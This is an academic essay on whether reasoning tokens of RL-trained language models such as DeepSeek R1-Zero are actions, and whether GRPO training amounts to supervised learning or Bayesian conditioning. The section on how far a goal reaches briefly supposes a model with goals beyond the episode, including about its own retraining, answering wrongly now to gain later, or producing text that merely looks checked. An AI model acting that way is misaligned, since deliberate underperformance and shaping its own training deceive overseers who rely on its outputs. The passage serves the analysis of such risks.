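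Applying the stance to reasoning tokens means asking whether a goal or imitation better predicts what the model writes. Suppose a model has just written that 17 × 4 is 58. If it has the goal of answering correctly, it should catch the slip when it can. If it imitates people who write out solutions, it should catch the slip about as often as they do. Wang imagines a chess model that learns from weak players' games and blunders as they do. Imitation predicts its moves better than the goal of winning does, and the same should be true of a pretrained model that imitates worked solutions. R1-Zero's training raised its accuracy far above the base model's, so ascribing to it the goal of answering correctly becomes more useful. This ascription still has limits because, as Ward notes, language models also change their behaviour in response to spurious features of the prompt, which one would not expect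 from a model with a coherent goal.

A stronger argument for attributing beliefs and intentions to language models starts from how we ordinarily describe them. *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a survey by Millière and Buckner (2026), attributes this argument to Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever. They argue that we consistently and literally say that models answer questions, and that answering presupposes beliefs and intentions, so whatever justifies us in saying that models answer also justifies us in saying that they believe and intend. The same argument could be made from the remark that a model "checked" its sum. But whether we describe a model this way depends partly on the style of its prose, and DeepSeek deliberately gave R1 a conversational style that R1-Zero lacked.

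The best objection to the stance is that a system can look purposeful by accident. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that is just the right size to block a pipe. The rock is optimal for reducing the flow of water, but not because it has that purpose. The paper uses the example against a formal version of the stance, which defines an agent as a system whose behaviour compresses well with respect to an objective. Dennett could answer that physics predicts the rock perfectly well without goals. But nobody has an equally convenient physical description of a large neural network, so ascribing goals to one may be useful only because every other way of predicting it is too difficult.

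### Responding to different consequences

Kenton and colleagues propose that agents are systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but on a quarter of its attempts it slips on ice and ends up on the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Choosing right therefore wins the cheese with probability

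$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7,$$

and choosing left wins it with probability 0.3. If the cheese is on the right with probability 0.1 instead, the two figures swap, and a mouse that is aware of the change will go left. The rock stays where it is even if the pipe gets wider.

The mouse has to be aware of the change, and this condition affects which systems count as agents. Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. An existing thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, but its designers would probably have made a different thermostat if they had known about the change. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat alone is not an agent but that the thermostat together with its creation process is. They treat reinforcement learning the same way. The training process counts as an agent, while the learned policy in general does not, because it is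 frozen after training.

If DeepSeek's checking program had rewarded answers in base 8, training would presumably have produced a model that answers in base 8. If DeepSeek changed the program after training, the frozen model would still answer in decimal. So R1-Zero together with its training process shows counterfactual adaptation, but the frozen network alone appears not to.

A language model complicates this verdict because a user can tell it about a change, for example by writing in the prompt that only base 8 answers now count. If the model changes its reasoning accordingly, it has responded to a difference in consequences without retraining. Yet its policy is a fixed function from texts to token probabilities, and the announcement is just another input to that function. Millière and Buckner recall Ned Block's imagined machine that converses by looking up replies in a database of all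 possible exchanges. With suitable entries, that machine would respond to the announcement too. Adaptation of this kind is better evidence of agency when the consequences are unlike anything in the training data, because memorised responses are then less likely to explain it.

Including the creation process raises a different difficulty, because a pretrained model also passes if the people who wrote the worked solutions in its pretraining data count as part of that process. They would have written other steps if other steps had led to right answers, and a model that learned from them would then have written differently. Kenton and colleagues consider it an insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever creates them. But the result is informative only if one says which system is being tested: the frozen network, the network with its training, or something larger.

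### Looking ahead before acting

An agent in the minimal sense need not foresee anything. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) attributes a more demanding kind of agency to systems that use a model of their environment for forward search. He thinks it is reasonable to say that they act for reasons. R-Max, an algorithm he discusses in his earlier paper, works this way. It keeps one table that estimates which state follows each action in each state, and another that estimates the reward in each state. Before acting, it examines every sequence of actions up to a fixed length, adds up the expected rewards, and takes the first action of the best sequence. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) is stricter. It holds that the essential property of agency in general is the ability to construct counterfactual models of the outcomes of one's actions.

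R-Max's tables of outcomes influence its choices, so it comes close to having a represented goal. GRPO builds no such tables. A table of transitions wouldn't help much anyway, because when a model writes "wait", the result is always the same text with "wait" at the end. A useful forecast would cover how the model will continue and whether it will reach a right answer. Training might have led the network to compute something like this internally, but finding out would require experiments on its internal states.

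Forward search can also take place in the text. A model might write that factoring an equation would leave a cubic, that a substitution would leave a quadratic, and that it will therefore try the substitution. If the comparison guides what the model writes next, the chain of thought carries out a search and the substitution is an action for reasons. The tokens of the comparison are not themselves actions for reasons, because no earlier search selected them. Requiring an earlier search would start a regress, since each search would need another before it.

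Requiring forward search for all agency seems too strict. Butlin points out that neither AlexNet nor a network that learned to play Atari games by reinforcement learning does much reasoning when producing an output. They still produce their outputs for very different reasons, and this difference is hard to explain with a theory based only on what happens just before the output.

### Whether thinking is something people do

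Philosophers disagree about whether even human reasoning is a kind of action. Strawson (2003), in *Mental ballistics*, argues that little of it is. According to Seli (2017), in *Strawson's Case for Mental Passivity*, Strawson limits mental action to volition and preparation, such as setting one's mind at a problem or maintaining attention. One then waits for content to arrive. On this view, judging and deliberating are "ballistic", meaning that once begun, they run largely independently of the will. Wu, in *Mental Action and the Threat of Automaticity*, quotes Strawson's remark that the movement of reason to a decision is "distinctively rational reflex".

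Reasoning tokens fit Strawson's description rather well, since no step in sampling a token corresponds to an intention to write that token. But if this shows that tokens are not actions, it also shows that most human thoughts are not, so Strawson's view gives no reason to think that people act when they reason and models do not.

Seli objects that Strawson unreasonably demands direct control over the results of thinking, since we lack such control even over the mental events that Strawson accepts as actions. Jenkins, in *Reasoning and its limits* (2021), argues that the argument from missing intentions assumes both that every part of an action must itself be an action and that every action must result from a prior intention to perform it. Together, these assumptions imply that playing the piano is not an action, because someone who plays a fast, well-practised phrase may intend only to play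 the phrase, and never form an intention to strike an A with the ring finger. At least one of the assumptions must therefore be false. Jenkins also rejects the demand that an agent control an action at every moment, comparing it to the idea that agents must cause all their own actions, which leads either to an infinite series of earlier actions or to a mystery.

On this view, a single reasoning token could be like the A, and the whole chain of thought like the phrase. Whether the token is an action in its own right would then matter less than the dispute over the word "action" suggests. But Jenkins's pianist intends to play the phrase, and Jenkins describes reasoning as thinking that aims at working something out. He removes one objection to treating unplanned steps as parts of an action, but to show that a model's chain of thought is an action, one would still have to find something in the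 model that gives the whole chain an aim.

### Models that behave alike

Developers often make a capable small model by distillation, which here means training it by supervised learning to reproduce a larger model's responses. If someone distilled R1 so successfully that the copy responded to every prompt just as R1 does, the intentional stance would have to treat the two alike, since it depends only on behaviour. The frozen networks would also get the same result on Kenton and colleagues' test. But on Butlin's account, only R1 would be an agent.

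Butlin defends this verdict when he discusses supervised systems that mimic reinforcement learners. The instrumental value of the outputs helps explain why the mimic produces them, but only because that value shaped the mimic's training data. The mimic's own learning was not sensitive to what its outputs led to. Butlin similarly accepts that "swampman", an exact replica of an adult human that emerges by chance from a swamp, would not immediately be an agent.

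DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on rewritten R1-Zero responses before training it with reinforcement learning. So on Butlin's account, R1's tendency to write "wait" is partly copied and partly learned from consequences.

One can object to Butlin's view using the biology on which it draws. According to the selected-effects theory of function, a newborn's heart has the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts of that type contributed to reproduction by pumping blood, even though selection has not yet acted on this particular heart. By the same reasoning, a distilled model could inherit its goals from R1. Butlin could reply that distillation copies R1's outputs through supervised learning, which may produce any mechanism that matches them, while an exact copy of R1's parameters would preserve the mechanism too. The difference is real, but it seems a weak reason to call only one of two indistinguishable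 systems an agent.

The historical account is better at explaining why a behaviour exists than at predicting what a deployed model will do. For prediction, present dispositions matter more, and these are by stipulation the same in R1 and the perfect copy. Actual copies are imperfect, so a model that learned to succeed and a model that learned to resemble it might behave differently on problems unlike any in R1's responses. If they did, their different histories would be useful evidence for predicting their behaviour.

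Best-of-n sampling, by contrast, selects by outcome without learning. A program draws $n$ responses from a model, scores them and returns the best. If the model solves a problem on 20 per cent of its attempts and the scorer recognises right answers perfectly, at least one of eight attempts will succeed with probability $1 - 0.8^8$, or about 83 per cent. The model's token probabilities don't change. Butlin considers a related procedure, beam search, in which a translation system explores several possible sentences and compares their probabilities before committing to one. He denies that this is enough for agency, because the outputs are whole sentences and the system doesn't select them for their effects on future inputs. Best-of-n sampling isn't enough for the same reason. Yet the model and scorer together adapt to changed consequences. If the scorer begins to accept only base 8 answers,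 the program will return one whenever the model produces one, even though the model draws its tokens exactly as before.

Developers can also fine-tune a model on its own winning responses. This training is nominally supervised, as in distillation, but the data are the model's own outputs, selected by their consequences. This seems to satisfy Butlin's condition. The important distinction is therefore between learning from what others wrote and learning from what one's own outputs led to, which need not match the distinction between supervised and reinforcement learning.

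### How far a goal reaches

A model's goal could be modest. The narrowest plausible goal for R1-Zero is to get the present answer right, and it has succeeded or failed by the time it writes the end token. A broader goal would concern something beyond the answer, such as how later conversations go or whether developers retrain the model. Only a broader goal would give the model a reason to answer wrongly now to gain something later.

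Outcome training rewards a response for its own result, so a token receives no credit for anything that happens in a later episode. Even if training selects tokens for their effects, this supports only a goal that ends with the episode, though it does not rule out other goals. Ward emphasises that a model may not internalise the reward function as its goal. It might come to represent a goal that coincides with the reward during training but extends beyond the episode, or a more superficial one, such as producing text that looks carefully checked.

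Episodes can become longer. Ward notes that reinforcement learning can help language models that use tools pursue goals over longer periods in the real world. If developers reward a model for finishing a large software project, it may alter files and run programs over thousands of steps before it receives the reward. Even a goal that ends with the task may involve a good deal of the world outside the text.

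The method of Kenton and colleagues suggests how to tell these possibilities apart. An experimenter could keep the reward for the present answer fixed, change what the model is told about the answer's later effects, and see whether what it writes changes. Their method also separates ends from means by checking whether behaviour still depends on an outcome once that outcome no longer affects anything else downstream. Suppose a model's behaviour depends on whether its answer will be published, and publication affects its score. If the dependence disappears when publication no longer affects the score, publication is a means. If it persists, publication is among the model's objectives.

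A system can also have goals, however far-reaching, without having desires. According to Millière and Buckner, Butlin has since argued that desires require a system to use its goals in practical reasoning and to acquire a coherent, integrated set of them through learning. On this view, most language-model agents lack desires because designers specify their goals. The same survey describes Leonard Dung's view that agency has several dimensions. On his account, language models are goal-directed but score low on autonomy, because they depend on prompts, and on efficacy, because they do not interact directly with the physical world.

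### Three questions to ask of a reasoning token

The accounts leave three questions that evidence can address separately:

- **Are the tokens selected for their effects?** This is a question about training, and the answer could be yes for R1 and no for a distilled copy that behaves identically.
- **Does the system adapt?** It does if it would write different reasoning when its outputs had different consequences. The answer can change depending on whether "the system" is the frozen network or also includes its training.
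- **Does it represent a goal?** It does if some internal state stands for an outcome and the model uses that state to choose what to write. If there is such a state, one can go on to ask whether the outcome is the present answer or something beyond it.

A system can meet one of these criteria without meeting the others. Monte Carlo control selects actions for their effects without representing the states those actions lead to, and best-of-n sampling adapts to a new scorer even though training has not selected any actions.

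## The argument that the reinforcement learning vocabulary adds nothing

The deflationary reading also has a technical defence. In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), including Kambhampati, who refereed DeepSeek's paper, argue that DeepSeek's decision process is so simplified that reinforcement learning on it amounts to a kind of supervised learning. Their argument starts from the standard set-up, in which each state is only a record of past actions and training spreads one final reward evenly over all of them. If they are right, calling a reasoning token an action may add nothing to calling it part of a training example.

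### States that only record past actions

When a language model writes a token, the next state is always the old text with that token at the end. A robot that pushes a cup, by contrast, has to look to find out whether the cup slid or tipped over. Samineni and colleagues conclude that the model is assembling one of an enormous set of possible responses rather than moving through an environment, which makes training a contextual bandit problem with each possible response as an arm. They call this kind of MDP degenerate.

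This is mathematically correct, but it is equally true of problems that nobody would call a single choice. For a Rubik's Cube with a given scramble, the list of turns so far determines the position, so one could replace every position with a list of turns and treat every attempt at a solution as one choice among all possible lists. Someone solving the cube still has to decide turn by turn, and which turn is good depends on the earlier ones. The same is true of chess, where the starting position and the list of moves determine the board, although the opponent makes half of those moves.

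A text never returns to an earlier state as it is generated, while a Rubik's cube can. This is a more interesting difference from typical reinforcement learning than deterministic transitions, which *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) names as a key difference, because the cube is deterministic too. Many sequences of turns lead to the same cube position, so a solver that knows the value of a position can use it however it got there. Two different texts, however, are always different states. This would seriously limit a method that kept a table of values, but a neural network can respond similarly to "12 + 2" and "2 + 12" even though the formalism counts them as separate states.

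The bandit description also omits the structure that makes the problem learnable. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{5000}$ possible responses of 1,000 tokens, and an algorithm that treated them as unrelated arms would have to try each one. A language model can learn from 16 responses per question because it computes the probability of every response from the same parameters, token by token. *Tokenized Bandit for LLM Decoding and Alignment* (2025), which is about choosing tokens during text generation, treats a complete sequence as one arm but has the decision-maker choose it one token at a time, with no way to change earlier tokens. It relates the resulting problem to tree search.

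The premise is false for models that use tools. *SeeUPO* (2026) classifies multi-turn tasks as standard MDPs with real changes in the environment, even when each whole response counts as one action.

### One reward for every token

Samineni and colleagues add that GRPO "shortcuts" the problem of deciding which tokens deserve credit by giving every token in a response the same advantage, whereas reinforcement learning conventionally bases each decision on the return expected from that point.

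Even credit assignment, however, is part of the algorithm and not the decision process. The token-level MDP determines an advantage for each token, whether or not the algorithm estimates it. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) describes GRPO as differing from PPO only in how it constructs the advantage. Researchers can therefore change how they assign credit and keep the same states, actions and transitions. *VeriGate* (2026) adds supervision of individual steps because GRPO has no explicit mechanism for crediting them. *GRPO-VPS* (2026) does something similar, and describes an earlier method that rewards progress, measured by the change in the likelihood of eventual success.

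Even when every token in a response receives the same credit, training over many responses can favour correct reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proves that GRPO does so on average, assuming that correct reasoning leads to right answers more often than incorrect reasoning does.

### Turning GRPO into supervised learning

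The centre of the paper is a derivation. Samineni and colleagues begin with the GRPO objective and drop the penalty for drifting from a reference model, citing evidence that it matters little when clipping is in place. They then assume that every ratio $w_{i,t}$ lies inside the clipping range, so clipping changes nothing. Response $i$ now contributes

$$L_i = \frac{\hat{A}_i}{|y_i|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|} w_{i,t}.$$

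If rewards are either 0 or 1, only two advantages can occur in a group. Let $p$ be the fraction of right responses, and ignore groups where $p$ is 0 or 1, which produce no update. Then

$$\hat{A}^{+} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad \hat{A}^{-} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}.$$

One right response in four gives the same +1.73 and −0.58 as before. Write $g_{i,t}$ for the gradient of the token's log-probability. The gradient of $w_{i,t}$ is $w_{i,t}\, g_{i,t}$, so the update for the group is

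$$\frac{1}{G} \Big[ \sum_{i \in \text{right}} \frac{\hat{A}^{+}}{|y_i|} \sum_t w_{i,t}\, g_{i,t} + \sum_{i \in \text{wrong}} \frac{\hat{A}^{-}}{|y_i|} \sum_t w_{i,t}\, g_{i,t} \Big].$$

The update raises the log-probability of tokens in right responses, as supervised learning does with its examples, and lowers it for tokens in wrong ones. In the paper's final formula the two weights stand in front of the sums over responses. That step requires all the responses to have the same length. If the length is $T$ and the model has not changed since it wrote the responses, the ratios are all 1 and the update becomes

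$$\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{T} \Big[ \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{right}} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{wrong}} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \Big].$$

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) finds the same factor, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and describes GRPO as learning to discriminate between right and wrong samples.

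Samineni and colleagues call the supervised counterpart filtered iterative supervised fine-tuning. The current model writes several responses to each question, and a program marks each response as correct or incorrect. The method discards a question's responses if they are all correct or all incorrect. Training then makes the tokens in the remaining correct responses more likely and those in the incorrect ones less likely. The method keeps GRPO's ratios and clipping, but gives every correct response a weight of 0.5 and every incorrect one a weight of −0.5.

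Those weights equal the reward minus 0.5, so the "supervised" method is REINFORCE with a constant baseline of 0.5, apart from the features it shares with GRPO. The derivation therefore establishes a close resemblance between two policy gradient methods, one of which is called supervised.

### Where the training examples come from

Policy gradient methods resemble weighted supervised learning in every domain. For example, if a program learns an Atari game with REINFORCE, one can describe its training as weighted supervised learning on its own games. If this resemblance meant that language models were trained by reinforcement learning in name only, the same would be true of the Atari program.

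*On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) sets out the two kinds of update side by side. As directions of improvement, they are

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^\star) \sim \mathcal{D}} \big[ \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^\star \mid x) \big]}_{\text{supervised fine-tuning}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \big[ r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \big]}_{\text{reinforcement learning}}.$$

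On the left, $y^\star$ is a response from a fixed set $\mathcal{D}$ of expert demonstrations. On the right, the model generates $y$, which is weighted by its reward. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) likewise treats supervised fine-tuning as a special case in which all rewards are equal and the data do not depend on the model. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, say that most reinforcement learning on language models looks like supervised learning, except that the model being trained generates the outputs.

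Filtered iterative fine-tuning has the same problem. It also selects responses by their results, so it has both features that separated R1-Zero's reinforcement learning from its pretraining. Samineni and colleagues also write that the core value of reinforcement learning here is "on-policy exploration and outcome-based filtering", where on-policy means that the model learns from responses it has just written. The NeurIPS 2025 abstract of *RL in Name Only?* called the standard approach "effectively equivalent to outcome-driven supervised learning". A later version refers to an *on-policy variant* of such learning. With this qualification, the paper concedes most of what a defender of the word "action" would want from the training. The conference abstract also expresses continued belief in reinforcement learning "writ large" and presents the paper as a call for a better formulation.

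Davis and Recht show how closely the methods are related. Let $p$ now be the model's probability of answering a given question correctly. REINFORCE increases $p$ itself. Rejection sampling, which discards wrong responses and fine-tunes on the right ones, increases a quantity close to $\log p$. GRPO, in an idealised version with exact means and variances, increases $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. The slopes of these functions, which are 1, $1/p$ and $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, give the weight of the question under each method. A question that the model gets right 10 per cent of the time has a weight of 1 under REINFORCE, 10 under rejection sampling and 3.3 under GRPO. At 90 per cent, the weights are 1, 1.1 and 3.3.

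Their method also covers the weights of 0.5 and −0.5 if we leave out the division by length. With groups of five, the slope is $1 - \tfrac{1}{2}[p^4 + (1-p)^4]$, or about 0.67 at both 10 and 90 per cent. The slope is always positive, so these weights also raise the probability of a right answer. Davis and Recht compare the choice between GRPO and REINFORCE to the choice between two standard loss functions for classification, and see no general reason to prefer a scaled version of $p$ to $p$ itself.

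Other papers describe the same connection more neutrally. *NFT* (2025) introduces a supervised method that learns from a model's own wrong answers, proves it equivalent to GRPO under strictly on-policy training, and presents it as a link between supervised and reinforcement learning. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) classifies methods by whether they maximise expected reward. This criterion excludes distillation that trains a model to match another distribution, but it seems to group filtered iterative fine-tuning with GRPO.

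### The experiments on arithmetic

Samineni and colleagues compared the methods on two small Qwen-2.5 base models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The tasks were GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and Countdown, in which the model must combine three or four two-digit numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. Every method sampled five responses per question. The methods solved the following percentages of test problems.

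| Method | GSM8K, 0.5B | Countdown, 0.5B | GSM8K, 1.5B | Countdown, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.07 | 0.05 | 22.67 | 0.09 |
| GRPO | 55.87 | 37.73 | 78.24 | 71.43 |
| GRPO without the drift penalty | 55.19 | 42.43 | 76.87 | 70.82 |
| Filtered, right responses only | 51.71 | 44.01 | 74.98 | 53.57 |
| Filtered, wrong responses only | 55.27 | 0.00 | 76.04 | 0.00 |
| Filtered, both | 55.72 | 37.86 | 76.37 | 65.89 |

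When it uses both right and wrong responses, the filtered method nearly matches GRPO in three of the four columns, but it is 5.5 points behind on Countdown with the larger model. That gap may well be real, because with about 1,000 test problems, the standard error of such a difference from chance variation in the test alone is roughly two points. Using only right responses is the closest of these methods to ordinary supervised fine-tuning. It leaves the larger model almost 18 points behind on Countdown, although it was the best method for the smaller model. Dropping the drift penalty moved the smaller model's Countdown score by almost five points, though the derivation treats this change as harmless.

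Larger models gave similar results on GSM8K. Qwen3-8B reached 92.1 per cent with GRPO, 91.8 with PPO and 91.5 with the filtered method. DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct reached 82.4, 81.9 and 83.7 respectively. But it scored only 0.07 per cent before training, which is implausibly low for a 7-billion-parameter model already tuned for maths. The checker was probably rejecting the form of its answers, so part of what the model learned under all these methods may have been the expected format.

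GSM8K may also be a poor test for telling methods apart. Training only on wrong responses did about as well on GSM8K as any other method, but it solved no Countdown problems. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage or Method?*, list the success of negative-only training among several surprising claims about reinforcement learning, and connect these differing conclusions to how well the model and task are aligned. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, report that training on a benchmark's training set performs nearly as well as training directly on its test set, and conclude that current benchmarks are inadequate for evaluating progress in this field. Equal scores are therefore weak evidence that two methods produce equivalent models.

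*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026), a follow-up, tested the supervised method without fresh responses. Chaudhry trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on a synthetic task in which it filters and transforms a range of integers and reports, for example, how many are left. In the supervised condition, the untrained model wrote 192 responses to each problem, and training used only the correct ones. Chaudhry tuned this method over 27 runs and did not tune GRPO, but GRPO still beat it by 8.4 to 10.9 points, depending on the set of training problems. The supervised method hardly improved on the untrained model's 67.3 per cent.

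The supervised method closed 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap when it was allowed to sample again from the improving model, for three rounds in total. This weakly supports the idea that learning from the model's own current outputs matters, since rerunning the same evaluation on another machine could change a score by up to 2.3 points. GRPO also learned from wrong responses and refreshed its samples 300 times. Chaudhry does not think the result contradicts Samineni and colleagues, whose method samples from the current model throughout.

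Chaudhry also ran GRPO once with random rewards, and accuracy fell from 67.3 to 47.7 per cent. When the run used the same problems and random seed but rewarded correct answers, accuracy rose to 78.7 per cent. On this task, at least, the improvement depended on rewarding correct answers.

### Why the responses get longer

DeepSeek took R1-Zero's longer responses as a sign that the model had learned to reflect. Samineni and colleagues attribute them mainly to how GRPO distributes credit, in particular the factor $1/|y_i|$, which divides by the length of the response. If one response in four is right, a wrong response of 100 tokens gets a weight of −0.0058 per token, while a wrong response of 1,000 tokens gets −0.00058. Longer wrong responses are therefore penalized less per token, and shorter right responses are reinforced more.

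They checked this with the 1.5-billion-parameter model on Countdown. Under GRPO, correct responses became only slightly longer during training, while wrong responses became shorter at first and then much longer. The filtered method showed the same pattern when it trained on both kinds of response. When it trained on correct responses alone, lengths stayed fairly constant. This is good evidence that penalising wrong responses can lengthen them. But these responses were limited to 1,024 tokens, and the growth that impressed DeepSeek reached many thousands of tokens on much harder problems.

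Spreading credit evenly across tokens does not create this bias by itself, because without the division by length, every token of a wrong response has the same weight however long the response is. Chaudhry's version of GRPO weighted all the tokens in a batch equally, and responses still became longer. On problems larger than any in training, the share of responses that hit the length limit rose from 13 per cent to 47.5 per cent after training on problems of mixed difficulty. It fell to 7.5 per cent with random rewards, and to 10.5 per cent when the reward was only for stating a final answer. The last two figures come from single runs, but they suggest that rewarding right answers can lengthen responses without length normalisation. They do not show whether the extra text is useful checking.

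Where the length bias operates, it is hard to reconcile with the deflationary reading. By the REINFORCE formula, giving a response the weight $\hat{A}_i/|y_i|$ amounts to rewarding it by that amount. A wrong response therefore receives a smaller penalty if it is longer. If the model learns to ramble when it can't solve a problem, training has favoured the tokens that prolong the response because of their effect on this implicit reward, even though the developers did not intend that reward.

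### From the algorithm to the trained model

The derivation compares update rules, but the same update rule can train many kinds of policy, from a small table of probabilities to a network that searches internally. Showing that a reasoning model lacks goals would require evidence about what the trained network does or represents. Even if GRPO and filtered iterative fine-tuning produced identical models, that would only show that both are goal-directed or neither is.

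Writing the problem as a bandit doesn't settle whether the context window is part of the model. The bandit description therefore may not support the narrower conclusion that the model isn't an agent, even though Butlin does not generally count systems that solve bandit problems as agents.

*Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer to a claim about the trained system. It compares how parameters change under supervised and reinforcement learning, finds very similar structural patterns, and infers that the two kinds of training are effectively equivalent. That inference seems too quick, because two models can change in the same broad pattern and still learn different things. For example, supervised training on poetry and on algebra might alter a network in structurally similar ways without making the results interchangeable.

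Samineni and colleagues do undermine the inference from "trained by reinforcement learning" to "trained to plan". Nothing in GRPO requires planning, so if a reasoning model plans ahead, that ability came from pretraining or emerged because it helped produce right answers. But in their appendix they describe reinforcement learning as "selectively increasing the probability" of the thinking tokens that contribute to correct solutions. This means that training favours tokens for their effects, and calling the updates supervised does not contradict that.

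## Reasoning read as inference instead of action

A second deflationary argument concerns the trained model itself, rather than the ways of updating it that Samineni and colleagues compare. It treats the trained model as the base model conditioned on success, meaning that the trained model writes what the base model would have written in the cases where it got the answer right. The chain of thought is then a hidden variable that helps explain a right answer. On this reading, a model does not choose its thoughts in order to succeed, just as a doctor who infers an infection from a fever does not choose the infection.

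### Three thoughts

Suppose that a base model starts a multiplication problem with one of three thoughts, each leading to a right answer with a different probability.

| Thought | Base probability | Chance of a right answer | Product | Probability given a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| Multiply once | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Multiply and check | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.35 |

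The products add up to 0.26, the base model's overall chance of success. Dividing each product by this total, following Bayes' rule, gives the last column. Checking is the most reliable thought, but multiplying once is the most likely explanation of a right answer because the base model does it twice as often as it checks.

A pure maximiser ignores how common a thought was originally. If the way it answers after each thought stays fixed, it always multiplies and checks, and it succeeds 90 per cent of the time. A model that drew its thoughts from the last column and answered the same way would succeed only 53 per cent of the time.

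This contrast holds only if the way the model answers after a given thought stays fixed. Conditioning the entire response on success also removes the wrong answers, so the resulting model succeeds whichever thought it starts with. A maximiser with full control over its answers would likewise have no reason to prefer one thought to another. Real training falls between fixed answering and full control, since it changes how a network answers but cannot make it answer every hard problem correctly at once.

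### Reward with a penalty for drifting

The formal link between reward and conditioning comes from Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, who were writing about training on human preferences. They consider an objective that rewards the model but penalises it for drifting from the base model $\pi_0$:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right].$$

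The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Now define a new distribution by multiplying each base probability by the exponential of the reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives $R = \beta \log \pi^* - \beta \log \pi_0 + \beta \log Z$. Substituting this into the objective cancels the terms in $\pi_0$ and leaves

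$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is smallest when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) points out that the same proof underlies variational inference, a standard way of approximating a Bayesian posterior. The base model corresponds to the prior and the reward to the evidence.

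With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the exponential multiplies the odds of success by $e^{1/\beta}$. The base model in the example, which succeeds 26 per cent of the time, would reach 49 per cent at $\beta = 1$ and 98 per cent at $\beta = 0.2$. Every correct response gets the same factor, so their relative probabilities stay the same. As $\beta$ falls towards zero, the probability of a wrong response also falls towards zero, and $\pi^*$ approaches the base distribution conditioned on a correct answer.

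Korbak and his co-authors conclude that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for fine-tuning language models. They argue that without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, so the model loses its variety even if the reward is perfect. They credit the success of reinforcement learning with the penalty to minimising a divergence, because other methods that do this work well without being equivalent to reinforcement learning.

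Half of this argument, that less variety is a serious defect, holds for chatbots but not for reasoning models. A maths problem usually has one right answer, and developers have trained capable reasoning models without any KL penalty.

### Control is a kind of inference too

An agent can also choose its actions by conditioning on success. In *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, Levine (2018) gives each step of a decision process a yes-or-no variable that indicates whether the step is optimal. The probability of a yes is the exponential of the reward. He then infers which actions are likely, given that every step is optimal. A robot that plans a route this way is both performing inference and pursuing a destination.

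For a language model with a 0-or-1 reward, conditioning gives each token $a$ in state $s$ the probability

$$\pi_0(a \mid s, \text{success}) = \pi_0(a \mid s)\, \frac{Q_0(s,a)}{V_0(s)},$$

where $V_0$ and $Q_0$ are the base model's values, here its chances of success before and after it writes $a$. In the earlier arithmetic example, where "12" led to success 90 per cent of the time and the overall rate was 50 per cent, conditioning raises the probability of "12" from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.9 ÷ 0.5, which is 0.9. The value function from reinforcement learning therefore reappears inside the inference, and the conditioned model favours tokens according to what tends to follow them.

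The model also has to generate its thoughts before the outcome exists. *A First-Principles Theory of Slow Thinking and Active Perception* (2026) observes that a procedure for explaining a finished text can use the whole text when proposing the thoughts behind it, so a late sentence can change the best guess about an early intention. A model that is still writing has no finished answer to use, yet to match the conditioned distribution it must favour thoughts that will turn out well. It might do this by forecasting, or merely through habits instilled by training. The formula is the same in both cases, so it doesn't settle whether the model represents a goal.

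Inference also approaches maximisation as we condition on more successes. If we condition the three thoughts on two independent successes instead of one, checking rises from 35 to 59 per cent, and with ten it reaches 99.4 per cent. Repeated rounds of filtering and fine-tuning would have the same effect if the way the model answers stayed fixed, because each round conditions the previous round's model on success. More generally, Levine notes that ordinary reinforcement learning is the limit of his framework as rewards grow infinitely large.

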